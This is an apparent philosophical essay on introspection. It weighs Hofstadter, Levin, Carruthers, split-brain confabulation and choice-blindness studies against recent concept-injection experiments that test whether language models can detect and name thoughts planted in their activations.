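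A self-model can also leave out most of what goes on inside the system. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) set a much higher standard for introspection in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to construct a program that has a full description of itself and simulates its own operation. They judge that current language models have only partial access to their own workings. Clara falls far short of the standard too. She knows where her hand is and roughly how she feels, but reflection will never tell her how her visual cortex combines the images from her two eyes, and she doesn't need to know that to fix a torn sack.

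### Hofstadter's loop

*Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind* (Nenu, 2022) describes the cognitive scientist's account of how the self-model develops. Hofstadter thinks that brains contain "symbols", groups of neurons that fire together when a creature perceives or thinks about a certain kind of thing, such as a dog. Natural selection favours creatures that can classify food and predators. Since a creature is always present in its own surroundings, Hofstadter expects it to develop a symbol for itself too. In humans, this self-symbol tracks which other symbols are active. It is rudimentary in a newborn and grows as the child acts, sees how people and things respond, and revises her picture of who she is.

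Hofstadter calls the self a strange loop, a hierarchy in which someone who seems to keep moving up arrives back where she started. In M. C. Escher's picture of two hands, for example, each hand draws the other, but Escher drew both from outside the loop. In the mind, neurons take Escher's place, because they follow ordinary physical laws and form no strange loop themselves. Hofstadter thinks the self's apparent power over neurons is ultimately an illusion, though one that helps people make sense of what they do.

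Hofstadter thought that a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 was the key to all this. Gödel gave every formula of arithmetic a code number, so that formulas about numbers could also describe formulas. He then constructed a formula, *G*, which under the code states that *G* has no proof in the system. If the system is consistent, *G* has no proof there. Combining axioms forever would never reveal why, but the reason is clear to anyone who understands what *G* states. Hofstadter concluded that a formal system rich enough to do arithmetic can't avoid describing itself, so perhaps a brain rich enough to mirror the world can't avoid it either. He also concluded that what something means can explain what happens at a lower level, as the meaning of *G* explains why nobody finds a proof.

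Nenu thinks the second lesson doesn't require Gödel. He describes a chess position in which White still has all eight pawns and one of White's bishops is on the far side of the board, although the pawns that shut it in haven't moved. No legal game can reach this position, because the bishop couldn't have got out and, with no pawn missing, it can't be a promoted pawn. A little reasoning about the whole position shows this, but moving the pieces around in search of a route never would.

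The first lesson is not much stronger. Logicians know how to build self-referring formulas in any suitable system, but nobody knows how to build a self-symbol out of neurons. A formal system contains infinitely many such formulas, none of them special, while Clara seems to have one self, which changes and will eventually die. Nenu also finds a technical mistake. Hofstadter suggests that what a self-referring formula states about its own provability settles whether it has a proof. But logicians have constructed three formulas that each state their own provability, and the system proves one, refutes another, and can neither prove nor refute the third. They differ only in how they express "provable". Hofstadter could insist on the standard way of expressing it, but applying that rule requires knowing how the formula was built, and nobody knows this about the self-symbol. Nenu concludes that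 the heavy mathematics is "largely unnecessary", though he admires much of the rest of Hofstadter's theory.

Gödel's construction doesn't settle which rival reading is correct either. *G* is ordinarily read as a statement about whole numbers that doesn't mention itself. It describes itself only under the code Gödel chose, and he could have chosen a different one. A mind that tried to fix the meaning of its states by this kind of self-reference would first need something to fix the code. Hofstadter answers that brain patterns get their meaning by matching patterns in the world, but the pattern in the lamp box matched several functions at once.

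### How long the reader has to last

These accounts require very different things of a self. Perry's shopper has to last only long enough to have a thought and act on it. Metzinger requires no self, only a model that the brain keeps up to date. Hofstadter's loop takes years to develop, but the self that lasts is just the pattern, not something that has it. Other philosophers hold that genuine introspection needs a subject who persists, so that whoever reports a state is the one who was in it.

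The stricter view has some merit because every act of self-reading takes time. When Clara found the knot in her handkerchief on Tuesday, she was reading a message from Monday. In *Self-Improvising Memory*, Levin (2024) extends this idea to biology, describing a life as a series of momentary selves, or "Selflets", each perhaps a few hundred milliseconds long. On this view, a memory is a message that an earlier self has left in the body, and later selves must interpret it. Recall isn't simple reading either, since remembering something alters the stored trace.

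Levin illustrates this with a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly. Much of its brain breaks down and forms again, yet some memories survive. Suppose the caterpillar learned to find leaves near a red disc. The butterfly drinks nectar and flies, so it has no use for leaves or for the movements that took the caterpillar to the disc. The memory can help only if the butterfly somehow treats the disc as a sign of food and flies to it. Levin concludes that living things preserve what matters in a memory and improvise the rest.

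The butterfly may give the old trace a new meaning. Or the trace may have been about food all along, and leaves were the only food the caterpillar knew. Or the trace may have meant leaves, and the butterfly misreads it in a useful way. All three descriptions fit the same tissue and behaviour, so the example doesn't show what gives a trace its content. It does suggest that the reader can change a great deal without making the message useless. Tuesday's Clara can benefit from the knot even if she is, strictly speaking, a different reader from Monday's Clara.

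The drawback is that, if Levin is right, she can't vouch for Monday's intentions on the ground that they were hers. She has to interpret the trace they left as best she can, much as a stranger would, though she has far more to go on.

### A reason for the shovel

To test how well people read themselves, an experimenter has to know something about a person's mind or behaviour that the person may get wrong. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux could do this with a patient known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of his brain. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to the right of where he was looking and a snowy scene to the left. Each half of the brain receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field, so the left half, which controlled his speech, received information only about the claw, and the right half only about the snow. When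 P.S. chose related pictures from a set, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew that the shovel went with the snow, but the speaking half of P.S.'s brain lacked that information. P.S. could see what his left hand had chosen, and he gave an explanation that fitted what he could see, without offering it as a guess. Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to a system in the left hemisphere that he calls the interpreter. Levin mentions a similar case, in which a clinician triggers an electrode in a patient's brain without warning, and the patient laughs and says he was thinking of a joke.

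These cases show that a person can explain his own behaviour as an observer would and sound as sure as if he knew the reason. They don't show how often other people do this, because few patients have had the operation, fewer could take part in such tests, and P.S.'s speech depended on a hemisphere that had no access to information about the snow.

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a comparable result in ordinary shoppers. They asked passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. The shoppers presumably talked about the quality of the knit because that is the sort of reason people have for preferring stockings.

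The philosopher Peter Carruthers builds a general theory on results like these. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he argues that people learn about their own beliefs and decisions through the same ability they use to understand other people. Clara works out what a friend thinks from what the friend says, does and looks at. In his view, she works out her own thoughts in the same way but with better evidence, which includes her inner speech, mental images and feelings. She doesn't notice herself interpreting because the process is fast and relies on the assumption that minds know themselves directly. Carruthers makes an exception for sensations such as pain, which he thinks people can access much more directly than their opinions.

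Clara often seems to know what she thinks while sitting still with nothing to observe. Carruthers replies that she can still observe her inner speech and images. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives volunteers a beeper that goes off at random moments, and asks what was in their minds just before. But some report definite thoughts that involved no words or images at all. Carruthers suggests that they were quickly interpreting themselves from their circumstances and behaviour. He may be right, but if every such report counts as unnoticed interpretation, it is hard to see what a volunteer could say that would count against his theory.

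If Carruthers is right, Clara is closer to Ruth's and Omar's position than she thinks. When she hears herself silently say "that comes to forty pounds", she still has to interpret that sentence. His theory also requires that her beliefs already have contents when she interprets them, because otherwise her interpretations couldn't be true or false.

### The swapped photograph

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published in 2005. Participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and said which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen, and they explained the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants let 87% of the swaps pass without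 comment, and even after the experiment they had failed to report 70% of them. Some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected, such as the woman's earrings. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps choice blindness.

*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference in certainty, detail or emotion between people's explanations of their genuine choices and of swapped ones. People may have been making up reasons for their genuine choices too, rather than remembering them, but the measures may also have been too crude to pick up a difference.

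The low rate of detection has held up in another setting. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who noticed 27 of the 160 swaps (16.9%) at the time and never complained about a genuine photograph. But three-quarters of the participants had noticed something. Twelve objected to at least one swap during the task, and another twelve mentioned a problem like this when the researchers asked afterwards.

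Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice a swap and keep quiet. Nobody in these experiments asks participants to report mistakes, and a participant might think she pressed the wrong key, or feel awkward about accusing the experimenter. The researchers ran two computer versions, with 41 and 23 people, swapped the picture in 8 of 30 rounds, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened in swapped rounds whether or not the person said anything, and the researchers conclude that people are much less blind to their own choices than earlier work suggested.

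A wider pupil shows that something in the nervous system registered the swap, but it doesn't show that the person knew about it. Also, only eleven people in the first experiment supplied data on swaps that they mentioned neither at the time nor later. Still, the result suggests reading the 87% as a measure of how often people kept quiet, since they may have known about the swap in many of those rounds. The reasons they gave are odd either way, because a participant who notices the swap and defends the wrong face anyway is no better at reporting her own mind than one who misses it.

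### A planted word

Nobody can put a known thought into Clara's head and ask whether she notices it. Researchers can do something like this with language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Each layer of a running model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can change.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with the Claude models made by Anthropic, his employer. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might plant a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. He counted an answer as a success only if the model reported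 the planted thought before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly. Otherwise the pattern might simply have pushed the model into saying "bread", and the model could have inferred from its own words that the thought had been planted.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, passing about 20% of the time when Lindsey planted the word in the best layer at the best strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing planted. Planting a word didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so the planted pattern wasn't just making it agreeable. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and he doesn't claim that they have experiences.

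In another experiment, Lindsey inserted "bread" into the model's previous answer, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the activations before the word, the model said it had intended the word. It claimed a word it hadn't produced, much as Johansson's participants defended a choice they hadn't made. Here, though, the researcher had altered the record that the model's answer seems to depend on, so the answer was reasonable given that record, though false.

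Later experiments on open-weight models have separated detecting a planted concept from naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) concentrates on Gemma 3 27B, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) covers models that take in both images and text, including Qwen3-VL-8B. For the two largest models, the table gives the best detection and naming results from any layer, so a model's two results may come from different layers.

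| Model | Detected a planted concept | Detected and named it | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | 0% |

When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases, whatever the planted concept was. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then fill in a common, concrete word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may sense that something has affected them and supply a plausible explanation. They think that when a model does name the planted concept, the planted pattern has pushed it towards saying that word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also finds that detecting a planted concept and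 naming it depend on largely separate parts of the network. One group of parts responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses another group, which otherwise makes the model answer no.

Even detection is less impressive than the absence of false alarms suggests. With a concept planted at one of the better settings, Qwen3-235B also said in 29% of its answers that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when Lederman and Mahowald asked about planted thoughts, so the effect is real, but part of it is a general readiness to report something odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models can't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to the text they are reading. Similarly, a person who feels strange but can't tell whether the cause is her mood or the smell of paint has noticed something, but not clearly by introspection.

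Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which one, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. A guess would be right 11.1% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance came in the first layer, and 37.7% when an equally strong one came six layers later. But a very simple classifier trained on the same activations was right 99.1% of the time. It was nearly as good early in the model's training, when the model itself did no better than chance, and it beat chance even on a network with random weights. The disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, so the model may be able to locate it without knowing much about its own workings.

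Other results are mixed. One model in *Did I See It or Think It?* named the planted concept in 31.3% of trials and gave false alarms in 0.3% of 972 trials. But according to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), language models don't report planted pain states when researchers give them a list and ask which item best describes any change they notice. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated a year's worth of these experiments on many models and calls the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors explain much of the apparent introspection in the models that outsiders can study, and that AI companies must show their own models are different.

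### What a wrong answer presupposes

An experimenter can't call any of these answers wrong without knowing the right one. In the human experiments this is easy, because the right answer is usually a public fact. Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew which picture they had flashed, and Johansson's team knew which photograph a participant had pointed to, so neither had to interpret a brain state. In the experiments on language models, the right answer depends on how the experimenter interprets the model's internal states. Lindsey took a pattern to stand for bread because it appeared when the model was about to discuss bread.

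In one variation, Lindsey planted the reverse of a concept's pattern, made by changing the sign of every number in it. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 noticed these reversed patterns about as well as the ordinary ones, and said they were about things like mirrors, water and Pennsylvania. Since nobody knew what the reversed patterns meant, if they meant anything, Lindsey couldn't tell whether the model had read them correctly. He suspected it was making up its answers.

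So the success rates measure how well a system finds out what its states already mean. They can't test the other sense of self-interpretation, in which reading a state gives it its meaning. If the model's answer had given the pattern its meaning, "mirror" would have been correct, but so would any other answer. Wittgenstein considered somebody who names a private sensation and has no independent check on whether she uses the name consistently. He objected that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so the word "right" has no use there.

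The human errors also don't refute the view that Clara gives her present thoughts their meaning. P.S. was wrong about why he pointed to the shovel, and Johansson's participants were wrong about which face they had chosen a moment before. Someone can be wrong about causes and past actions and still have complete authority over what she is thinking now.

Grassi and colleagues cite earlier reports that accepting a swapped choice in a choice blindness experiment can change people's preferences, so a participant who defends the wrong face may come to prefer it. Her explanation would then have caused a new preference, just as talking about something can change one's mind, but her claim to have preferred that face at the start would still be false. The new preference is also a brain state with a content, and the experiment doesn't explain how it got that content.

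Suppose an experimenter tries to settle Ruth and Omar's disagreement by the same method. She stimulates the cells that carry one of the numbers in Clara's sum and asks Clara which number came to mind. Clara says "five". By Ruth's labels the state stood for 5 and Clara is right, but by Omar's it stood for 32 and she is wrong. The experimenter might prefer Ruth's labels because they make Clara reliable, much as David Lewis preferred an interpretation of Karl on which Karl's beliefs fit his evidence. That is a sensible rule, but the experiment then assumes Clara's reliability instead of showing it. Omar can also explain her answer by saying that the cells between the patch and her tongue convert each number into its logarithm, which turns 32 into 5, so he and Ruth will predict the same word on every trial.
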